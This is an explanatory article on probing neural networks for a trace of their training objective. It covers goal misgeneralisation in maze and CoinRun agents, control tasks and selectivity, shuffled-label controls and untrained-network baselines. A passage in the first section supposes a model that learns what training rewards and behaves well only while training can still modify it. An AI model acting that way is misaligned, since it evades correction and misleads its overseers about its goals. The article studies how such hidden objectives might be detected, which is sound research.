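# Control tasks and baselines for probes that look for a model's training objective

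## What would it mean to find a training objective inside a model?

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network holds. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal activity, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of each input from that record. The method spread in the second half of the 2010s among researchers who wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar, such as a word's part of speech or the tense of a sentence. People concerned with AI safety have since used it to ask whether a trained system contains a trace of the objective that training rewarded, and whether the system still pursues that objective or now pursues a different one.

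A probe that predicts a property well does not by itself show that the network computed that property. The property may have been plain in the input, or the probe may have computed it itself. Telling these cases apart requires comparisons, which are hard to choose before knowing what a probe could find.

### One maze agent and its objectives

Suppose an agent moves through mazes. It receives a picture of the maze, picks a direction at each step, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the coin is in the top right corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained nearly this agent, using a piece of cheese instead of a coin. When they moved the cheese to random squares, the agent ignored it and went to the top right corner. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs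 from incompetence because the agent could still navigate mazes well.

The training objective is the reward or loss that training optimised, which here is reaching the coin. A proxy is a feature that correlated with the training objective during training and may drive behaviour in its place. Here the proxy is the top right corner, and no score on the training mazes could have distinguished it from the coin. Varying the coin's position helps, but it can take a lot of variation. Langosco and colleagues enlarged, step by step, the corner region in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept navigating by location until the region was quite large. CoinRun is a platform game whose coin is normally at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that CoinRun agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level did learn to seek the coin wherever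 it was.

The third term, mesa-objective, comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who call the training objective the "base objective". For them a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour does not decide the matter. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle and optimises nothing. Sometimes, though, training may produce a network that is itself an optimiser, and the mesa-objective is whatever that network searches for. In symbols, training picks the parameters θ* as follows:

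θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The policy π_θ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Training scores only the policy, and only on training data, so a model can score well with any mesa-objective that yields good actions on that data.

Two maze agents could behave identically even though only one has a mesa-objective. The first lists candidate paths, scores each by how close it ends to the top right corner, and takes the best. Its mesa-objective is to reach the corner. The second goes up or right whenever it can and turns back at dead ends. It has no mesa-objective, although an observer would credit both agents with the same goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, so for the agent they trained, it is safer to call the corner a proxy than a mesa-objective.

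### Why look for an objective that no longer drives behaviour?

Even if the agent heads for the corner regardless of where the coin is, one reason to look for the coin inside the network is that a network can represent its training objective without having it as a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalising the base objective, where training reshapes the mesa-objective until the two agree, from modelling it, where the network learns the base objective as a fact about the world. A maze agent far more sophisticated than any of these might have learned that training rewards coins, and collect them only for as long as training could still modify it. Its behaviour in training would be perfect, so finding the training objective inside it would not be reassuring. The 2019 argument for this possibility is speculative, but it shows why we need separate evidence that a model has the objective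 as a goal, beyond evidence that it represents it.

A more practical reason is that dormant information can come back into use. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes language models in which further training had suppressed the ability to write stories with a twist. At the lower learning rate, none of the training methods removed a meaningful amount of the relevant information from the network's internal activity, and a little retraining restored the ability. Such persistence can also be useful, as in the image classifiers studied in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), which rely on a misleading feature, such as colour, instead of the one that matters. The neglected feature usually remained readable inside the network if the misleading one was not perfectly reliable in training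 or if the two did not differ too much in complexity.

Agents that misgeneralise their goal seem to vary in whether they still internally represent the object they were trained to reach. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top right 5×5 squares. The network sometimes ignores cheese placed elsewhere, but they found eleven groups of internal values, about halfway through the network, that track the cheese's location. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reached the opposite conclusion about a CoinRun agent. They trained a second policy to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help. Given the raw image, that policy asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was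 absent. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to base its decisions on ledges. This evidence is indirect because nobody trained a probe for the coin's location.

The two results need not conflict. The CoinRun coin was always at the right-hand end in training, and "keep going right" is a much simpler rule than "find the coin", so both exceptions for image classifiers plausibly apply. The two teams also looked at different depths. Trinh and colleagues took their features from the second-to-last layer, and *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that image classifiers typically lose the feature that matters in the later parts of the network.

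### Probes and their scores

A layer is one stage of a network's computation, and its activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. The maze network of Mini and colleagues has 15 convolutional layers, which scan an image with small filters. At the point they studied, the network represents each maze as 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the activations of network *f* at layer *l* on input *x* as *f_l(x)*. The probe is a function *g* that maps *f_l(x)* to a property *z*. The researcher freezes the network before training the probe, so only the probe learns.

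A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the formula as ŷ = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *h* is the activations, *W* and *b* are what the probe learns, and *g* turns the result into a prediction (for classes, into probabilities). A multilayer probe, or MLP, puts one or more non-linear layers between the activations and the prediction, so it can detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss. A property is decodable if a stated kind of probe predicts it from the activations better than a stated baseline does, and the term means little unless both are specified.

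Researchers score a probe on held-out data, examples it was not trained on. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) splits its data by episode, one full run of the game, because neighbouring moments in a run are nearly identical and would leak answers if they were divided between the training and test sets.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Mini and colleagues used three distances in the maze to predict whether their agent would go to the cheese, and were right 82.4% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Allchin rescales such figures as (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority), which turns 82.4% into about 0.38, where 0 matches always guessing the most common answer and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is more misleading when one label is much more common than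 the others. In the planning tasks of *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), invalid actions often make up over 90% of the labels, so a probe can score 90% by always answering "invalid". Such a probe has a low macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, weighted equally. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's cases that the probe found). With 90% invalid actions, the probe's F1 is about 0.95 on the common class and 0 on the rare one, so its macro F1 is about 0.47.

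AUC applies when the probe gives a score for a yes-or-no question. It is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance. R-squared applies when the probe predicts a quantity, such as the fraction of a task's time remaining, which is the label in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models. It is 1 − Σ(*y* − ŷ)² / Σ(*y* − ȳ)², which compares the probe's squared errors with those of always predicting the average ȳ.

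### A fixed objective gives a probe nothing to learn

Suppose a researcher wants to read "reach the coin" from the maze agent's activations. She records the activations on ten thousand mazes and labels each maze with the training objective, which is the same every time. A probe with *W* set to zero and the answer stored in *b* is right on every maze, and it would be equally accurate if given another network's activations or random noise.

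When the label is constant, the usual scores are uninformative. Accuracy is 100%, but so is the majority baseline. AUC is undefined because there are no "no" cases to rank, and R-squared is undefined because its denominator is zero. Belinkov notes that training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the property and the activations. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the property, which is zero for a constant, so neither a larger probe nor a better choice of layer would help. The objective may well have affected the weights that shape every response, but a probe trained inside one model on one fixed objective cannot detect that effect.

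A probe can look for an objective signal, a quantity that depends on the objective and varies between inputs. For the maze agent, that might be the reward at this step, the value of the current position (the reward to expect from here on), or the location of the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grid worlds drawn in text, and trained linear and MLP probes for the positions of the agent and the goal. They recovered a coarse map, encoded non-linearly. They argue for looking inside the model partly because behaviour alone is ambiguous. An agent that fails may have the right goal but lack the ability, and one with the wrong goal may behave well when that is to its advantage.

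The signal has to vary in the probe's data, whether or not it varied in the network's training data. A coin that never left the corner in training is still a valid target for a probe if the researcher moves it before recording activations. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes learned to predict a property that was constant throughout the model's own training data. The coin also has to move because, while it sits in the corner, "distance to the coin" and "distance to the corner" are the same label, so probes for the two would be identical. Behavioural studies face the same problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores its agents separately on the true goal and the proxy, using levels where the two differ.

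Even a well-chosen signal is not the objective. An agent that loses points for touching coins needs to know where they are as much as one that gains points. Value is closer to the objective, but one has to specify which value. The agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates value. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates rose at the end of the level and did not discernibly differ between images with and without a coin. When the actor could walk through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the critic rated the spot just before the wall most highly. A probe trained on the true expected reward would have a different target from one trained on the critic's output.

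The alternative is to let the objective vary between models. One can train many agents, some for coins and some for corners, and then train a classifier to tell them apart. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) does this for image networks, predicting from the weights which dataset or training algorithm produced each one. In *MLDS* (2021), with 1,000 networks per class, an MLP told five sources of training data apart with 99 to 100% accuracy. With a hundred sources, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 1% for guessing. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) comes closer to classifying objectives. It trains 50 agents on reward functions drawn from one distribution and 50 on reward functions from another, then classifies the trained policies using their choices of action rather than their activations.

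The drawback is that each model now counts as a single example. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares three models that score chatbot answers, all built from the same pre-trained starting point. One was trained on preferences for helpful answers, one on preferences for harmless answers, and one on both. This allows a clean comparison of their neurons, but a classifier that learned to tell the three models apart could rely on any difference between them, not just the objective.

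### Five readings of a successful probe

The researcher working with the single maze agent that seeks the corner moves the coin around, records activations, and trains a probe for the coin's location. The probe does very well on held-out pictures. This result has at least five possible explanations.

The probe may have learned the task itself. Suppose the held-out pictures come from the same mazes as the training pictures, a few steps later. A large enough probe can identify each maze by its walls and output the coin position it memorised during training. It then needs nothing from the agent's network except a way to tell the mazes apart. Control tasks, which give the probe random labels to memorise, are meant to detect this.

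A probe may also succeed because the input already contains the answer. The coin appears in the image as a patch of yellow pixels, and a probe trained directly on the pixels might find it just as well. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) includes a similar comparison. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, and a linear readout of one agent's activations predicted which landmark another would end up at. The study also tested the prediction from the agent's raw observation, which already contained every agent's position. Arghal and colleagues' text grids likewise include a symbol for the goal.

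In a closely related case, a probe succeeds because the architecture preserves the answer even without training. If the maze network has random weights, its convolutional filters still process each patch of the picture in place, so a yellow patch at the upper left changes the activations at the upper left. A probe can learn to find the patch from those changes, and its success would be real but would not depend on the reward. Belinkov cites several studies in which even random features carried significant information.

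A more interesting possibility is that training made the model compute the signal. The coin's position is a poor candidate because it is easy to see. Walking distance to the coin is a better one, since two squares on either side of a wall are neighbours in the picture but may be forty steps apart. If a probe can decode that distance from the trained network but not from the pixels or the random network, training probably helped the network compute it. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a grid world, subgoals never specified in the training data became linearly decodable deep in the network during training. Allchin's agents steer a counter that they never observe but could work out from the symbols they have seen. On a divisibility-by-three task, five times as much training raised the reward from 0.51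 to 0.95 of the best achievable, and the probe's margin over majority guessing from 0.02 to 0.34. On an odd-or-even task, the same extra training changed neither.

Finally, the model may also use the signal. The corner-seeking agent could compute the distance to the coin without using it, since activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, as Barez and colleagues point out. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the signal. Mini and colleagues overwrote their eleven cheese-tracking channels with values from another maze. The network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese lay elsewhere in that maze, against 11% when it lay in the same place, so the cheese's location still affects that network's moves, even on the way to the corner.

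## How do control tasks separate the model's knowledge from the probe's?

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, and every probe does this to some extent, because researchers train it on labelled examples. If the activations preserve everything in the input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn from them anything it could have learned from the input. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this with a camera. A network can learn to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them.

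In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They train the same probe a second time on the same activations, but on a task the model cannot have learned.

### One random label for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The right tag can depend on context, as "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have tagged this way. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that take context into account. The probe receives the activations for one word at a time and predicts that word's tag.

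To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang draw one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with tags drawn in roughly the proportions of the real data. Suppose "run" is assigned the tag for prepositions. Every occurrence of "run" in the training and test sentences is then labeled a preposition, whether it is a noun or a verb. If C(*v*) is the tag drawn for the word *v*, the label of the *i*-th word *xᵢ* in a sentence is C(*xᵢ*). The sentences, the activations, the 45 possible tags and the design of the probe stay the same.

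A control task must meet two requirements that Hewitt and Liang call randomness and structure. Randomness means that they draw each word's label independently, so ELMo cannot have learned the labels in training. Structure means that the label depends only on the word, so the probe can learn labels that carry over to new sentences. The probe can succeed by identifying the word and outputting the label it memorised for it, and grammatical information does not help.

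Control accuracy has a ceiling, because a probe can only guess the labels of words it didn't see in training. If 95% of the words in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences, the best possible control accuracy is 95%, plus whatever the probe gets by guessing on the other 5%. A probe close to the ceiling can memorise arbitrary labels for nearly all the words it saw in training. Many words nearly always have the same tag, so such a probe could also tag most text correctly by memorising each word's usual tag, without using anything ELMo had learned about context.

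### Selectivity

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's extra 0.1 points on the real task may come from the probe and not from ELMo, because the MLP can memorise much more than the linear probe.

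The MLP's selectivity of 4.5 shows that it could have memorised a great deal, though not that it reached 97.3% accuracy by doing so. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's selectivity of 26.0 doesn't measure how much linguistic information ELMo encodes, because that probe also memorised a good deal on the control task.

There is some evidence that the two probes do the task differently. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each and inspected their errors. The MLPs were better at telling nouns from adjectives, but they often tagged words in singular names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. One hypothesis is that the MLP separately detects that a word belongs to a name and that it looks plural, then combines the two into a distinction that ELMo itself does not encode. Hewitt and Liang did not test this further.

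Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog". In the control version, each distinct word gets one of three rules at random: it always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position for each word would not work because sentences vary in length. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a matrix of learned weights.

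| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Part of speech, MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency, bilinear with dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Dependency, MLP | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
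| Dependency, MLP with dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Dependency, MLP with weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The MLP's selectivity on dependencies is below zero, which means it predicted the control task's three arbitrary rules more accurately than it predicted English grammar. Selectivity depends on how hard both tasks are, and memorising one of three rules for each word is different from memorising one of 45 tags, so the 6.6 for dependencies and the 26.0 for parts of speech are not comparable. The dependency results also show a drawback of insisting on selectivity. MLPs were the most accurate probes on this task even after tuning, which suggests that ELMo holds some information about syntax that a bilinear probe cannot reach.

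### How to make a probe more selective

Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 was the most effective change for part-of-speech tagging. It lowered real accuracy by a tenth of a point and control accuracy by twelve points. Training on less data also worked for this task, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn thousands of unrelated facts. For dependencies, training on less data lowered real accuracy too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the probe, worked better for that task, but only at some settings.

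Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe in 2019. It did little for MLPs, and the part-of-speech MLP's selectivity fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping the training early also made little difference to part-of-speech tagging, although it helped MLPs on dependencies. Dropout probably failed because researchers use it to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and a probe that has memorised a label for every word has no such gap, since the same words appear in the test sentences with the same labels. Dropout did help the simple probes. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, more than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang eventually chose for that probe.

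Simple probes have remained more selective on later models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks on 25 language models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. They probed for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). On average, linear probes were more selective than MLPs for both.

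Their results also show a limit of the method. Selectivity for inflection was between 0.4 and 0.6 (40 to 60 percentage points), but for the lexeme it was close to zero, even in early layers where probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy. Li and Subramani take this to mean that surface correlations explain most of the accuracy. A simpler explanation is that a word form nearly always has the same lexeme, so a probe can learn the real task the same way it learns the random one, by memorising a label for each word form. Selectivity would then be low whatever the model knew. The same problem can arise for rewards if a given state always earns the same reward. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) asks why anyone should penalise memorisation at all, since it is part of knowing a language.

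### Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang reproduced this with their linear probe, which scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Since the first layer is closer to the input, its activations may make it easier to tell which word is present, and a probe can exploit that. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy reflects access to word identity more than knowledge of parts of speech.

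According to the blog post, the result only reopens the question and does not confirm this account. The result is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest when they write that the second layer is more selective for all probes and both tasks. With the bilinear probe on dependencies, the first layer has both higher accuracy (89.7% against 84.5%) and higher selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

Selectivity can also help when a trained network and an untrained one give nearly the same accuracy. Hewitt and Liang ran an MLP probe on a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights, and it tagged 97.1% of words correctly, compared with 97.0% for ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the trained layer, so word identities were harder to read from the trained layer, and the probe must have used other information to reach a similar accuracy. The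 similar accuracies therefore don't show that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech. The linear probe gives stronger evidence, because on the second layer it could memorise only about 65% of the random labels but got 96.6% of the real ones right.

### Why shuffled labels are a weaker test

Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels or drawing new ones example by example, so "run" might be labeled a preposition in one sentence and an adverb in the next. The labels are still random, but they no longer have the structure of the original control task. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes control tasks this way, as random labels assigned to inputs, and doesn't mention that the labels should recur.

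The omission matters because researchers score probes on held-out data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that large image networks can fit random labels on their training images without error. Their test accuracy is no better than chance, because nothing connects the training labels with the test labels. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the expected test accuracy at no more than 1/*k* for *k* classes. A probe that can memorise its whole training set therefore scores the same on this control as one that can memorise nothing. If the classes are equally common, "selectivity" is just accuracy minus 1/*k*, which one could calculate without training a control probe.

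*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 language models, with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, on a three-way classification of the evidence available to the model. Across the models, probe accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 with shuffled labels.

A study can also lose the structure by accident. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each of 191 questions a fixed random answer letter, as Hewitt and Liang would, and reports the difference in accuracy as selectivity. But it uses five-fold cross-validation, so the probe is never tested on a question whose letter it could have memorised in training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses both kinds of control. Its classification controls give each word the same label in the training and test data, so a probe can score well by memorising words. For its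 regression tasks, on the statistics of short word sequences, it draws random targets separately for the training and test data. A sequence that occurs in both then has two unrelated targets, and memorising the first doesn't help the probe predict the second.

Some studies could have used a structured control that would have been informative. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained an MLP to predict from language models' activations whether two countries share a border. It was right 81 to 87% of the time. With permuted labels it was right about half the time, as they expected for a yes-or-no question, and they report selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37. But each country occurs in many pairs, so a probe could memorise that Iceland borders no other country and that China borders many, and do fairly well on new pairs without any geography from the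 model. To test for this, they could have given each country a random label and derived each pair's answer from its two countries' labels.

### The random-label control in *Reasoning Theater*

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that write out their reasoning settle on an answer long before their text reveals one. Its attention probe reads the activations from the beginning of the reasoning up to some point, learns which words to give most weight, and predicts which of four options the model will finally choose. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probe was right 87.98% of the time, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe that read one word's activations at a time.

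Boppana and colleagues trained the attention probe on random labels, and its accuracy was 28.24%, where chance was about 28%. They conclude that the probe reads out information that is already present and does no extra computation. The control cannot support that conclusion. A probe powerful enough to ignore what DeepSeek-R1 has worked out, take the wording of the question from the activations and solve the question itself would also score about 28% when trained on random labels and tested on new questions.

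Their conclusion is probably still right. The attention probe only takes a weighted average of activations and classifies the result, which is hardly enough to answer exam questions. It also fails on DeepSeek-R1's early layers and starts to succeed at around layer 20. If it were solving the questions from their wording, it should have done better on the early layers, where the wording is presumably easiest to recover.

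Shuffled labels are still useful as a check on the experiment. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) correctly notes that they test whether held-out performance depends on the match between labels and activations, rather than on label balance or the fitting procedure alone. If a probe trained on shuffled labels beats chance, something is wrong with the experiment. Shuffling also shows how far a score can stray from chance by luck, which is important in small samples. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests whether probes on models of brain recordings can tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia. One probe scored 0.670, compared with an average of 0.517 over 100 shuffles, but the shuffled scores varied so much that about nine of the 100 were at least as high as the real one (*p* = 0.099).

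### Controls for position and other shortcuts

Hewitt and Liang's idea works for any recurring feature that a probe could use as a shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied it to position. They had a language model reason through a question step by step and saved its activations at every word. They then asked the model the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the last activations of this prompt with one of the saved sets. They labelled the saved set "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

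Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could use position as a shortcut, estimating how far along the reasoning was and predicting the usual success rate at that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls against this. The first gives each position one fixed random label, the same for every question, so that a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. It meets both of Hewitt and Liang's requirements, with positions in place of words. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes there.

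| Model | Real AUC | Control AUC, fixed label per position | Control AUC, shuffled within positions | Selectivity, fixed | Selectivity, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

Unlike ordinary shuffling, both controls leave the probe something to learn, so their AUCs are above 0.5. Position information raises the AUC a little, but far less than the real probe does. The selectivity against shuffling within positions was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest combination was Causal Judgement on Qwen, where the real probe's AUC was close to chance, at 0.524, and this selectivity was 0.042. The selectivity against the fixed labels was slightly negative for that combination.

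These controls rule out position as a shortcut, but not every other shortcut. The two sets of activations at the same position come from different questions, and some questions may be easier to rescue than others. A probe that only recognised the easier questions would pass both controls. One way to check for this is to compare recovering and failed activations within the same question.

The same kind of shuffling can hold several properties constant at once. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes a language model for word categories at 32 stages of training. One of its controls groups words that match in frequency, length, capitalisation and a few other properties, then shuffles the category labels only within each group. If rare, long words tend to belong to one category, the control probe can learn that too, so the real probe gets credit only for how much it outperforms the control.

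Another option is to let nothing recur between the training and test data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and allowed no word to appear in both sets. A probe could then do no better than chance on a word-based control task, so they ran none. For the maze agent, the equivalent is to test the probe only on mazes it has never seen. This prevents the probe from succeeding by memorising the answer for each word or maze, although smaller units may still recur. Language models split many words into pieces, and Datta and colleagues represent a word by the activations at its last piece, which different words can share. A clean split also does not stop a probe from learning a general rule by itself.

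### Does a control task measure the probe or the model?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, object that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. For their own probe, they put the tagging question to the language model GPT-2 as text and train only a prefix, a series of 200 artificial word vectors that comes before the question and steers the frozen model towards the right tag. They train no classifier on GPT-2's activations. The prefix tagged 94.28% of words correctly, compared with 94.01% for an MLP probe and 89.56% for a linear one.

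They then repeated the experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, from which a good probe should extract very little. The prefix scored 13.14%, barely more than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), while the linear probe scored 38.84% and the MLP 47.89%. This suggests that the prefix learns the least by itself. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang, which gives each word a random tag, suggested the opposite. The prefix scored 74.48% on this task with the trained GPT-2, so its selectivity was only 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe.

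Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by questioning the control task. They argue that if learning random labels depended only on the probe, it would learn them equally well from any activations. On the GPT-2 with random weights, however, control accuracy fell to 7.66% for the prefix, 45.71% for the MLP and 35.76% for the linear probe.

A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, which can be misread to mean that control accuracy is a fixed property of the probe. The probe does have to learn which label goes with each word, but it has to identify the word from the activations, and some activations make this easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers depends on this difference. Low selectivity may therefore come from a powerful probe, from activations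 in which words are easy to recognise, or from both.

The objection is a weaker defence of the prefix. The labels were drawn at random after GPT-2 was trained, and Li and colleagues trained only the prefix on them, so the prefix must have memorised them, with GPT-2 recognising the words. The prefix failed on random weights, but a plausible explanation is that it can act only through the network's own layers, not that it memorises poorly. Scrambling those layers disables the prefix as well as removing the knowledge it was supposed to find, whereas a classifier attached from outside still works. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, and concede that the prefix might learn the target task on its own. For the trained GPT-2, where they obtained the 94.28%, the control task is a better indication than the random-weights test of how much the prefix could have memorised.

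## How much can be decoded from a network that was never trained?

An untrained-network baseline measures how much of a probe's score comes from the input and the probe itself. The researcher applies the same probe to the same architecture with some or all of its weights randomised, and attributes to training only the trained network's improvement over this baseline. The baseline is often surprisingly high. For example, an MLP probe tagged nearly half of all words correctly from Li and colleagues' randomised GPT-2.

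### Why random layers keep the input

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Suppose the matrix *W* has *m* rows of independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/*m*. For two inputs *x* and *y*, the squared distance between *Wx* and *Wy* then equals, on average, the squared distance between *x* and *y*. It typically deviates from that average by a fraction √(2/*m*) of the average, or about 4.5% for 1,000 rows. Two different maze images therefore stay about as far apart after a random layer, and a probe can still distinguish them.

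A linear probe may decode as much from an untrained layer's activations as from its inputs. If the layer's random weight matrix *W* is square, it almost certainly has an inverse, and any weighted sum *w*·*x* of the inputs is also a weighted sum of the activations, because *w*·*x* = (*wW*⁻¹)·(*Wx*). Most layers also apply a non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This removes information from individual activations, but a wide layer usually has enough others to preserve it.

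Transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 and nearly all current language models, have another way of keeping the input. Each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, through what is called a residual connection. If *h*₀ is the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words at the start, the activations after *L* blocks are

*h_L* = *h*₀ + *F*₁(*h*₀) + *F*₂(*h*₁) + … + *F_L*(*h_{L−1}*)

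The sum at the last layer still includes the embeddings, apart from some rescaling, and the random blocks add something like noise. Even random embeddings are useful to a probe, since each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The probe can recognise the word and memorise its label, as it does in a control task.

### The first untrained baselines

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs (networks that read a sentence one word at a time) trained on several tasks, with an untrained LSTM as a baseline. MLP probes were trained to predict parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 finer labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The number of labelled sentences used to train the probes also varied. The table gives probe accuracies for the first layer of the untrained LSTM and of the language model with the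 most training data, which reads in both directions. The last column gives the accuracy of always assigning a word its most frequent tag.

| Task and share of probe training data | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 85.4 | 93.0 | 71.6 |
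| Supertags, 10% | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| Supertags, 1% | 60.9 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the labeled data, training the network seems to add only three points to part-of-speech tagging accuracy. When the probe is trained on 1% of that data, a few hundred sentences, training the network adds twenty points, and the probe on the untrained LSTM does worse than simply giving each word its most common tag.

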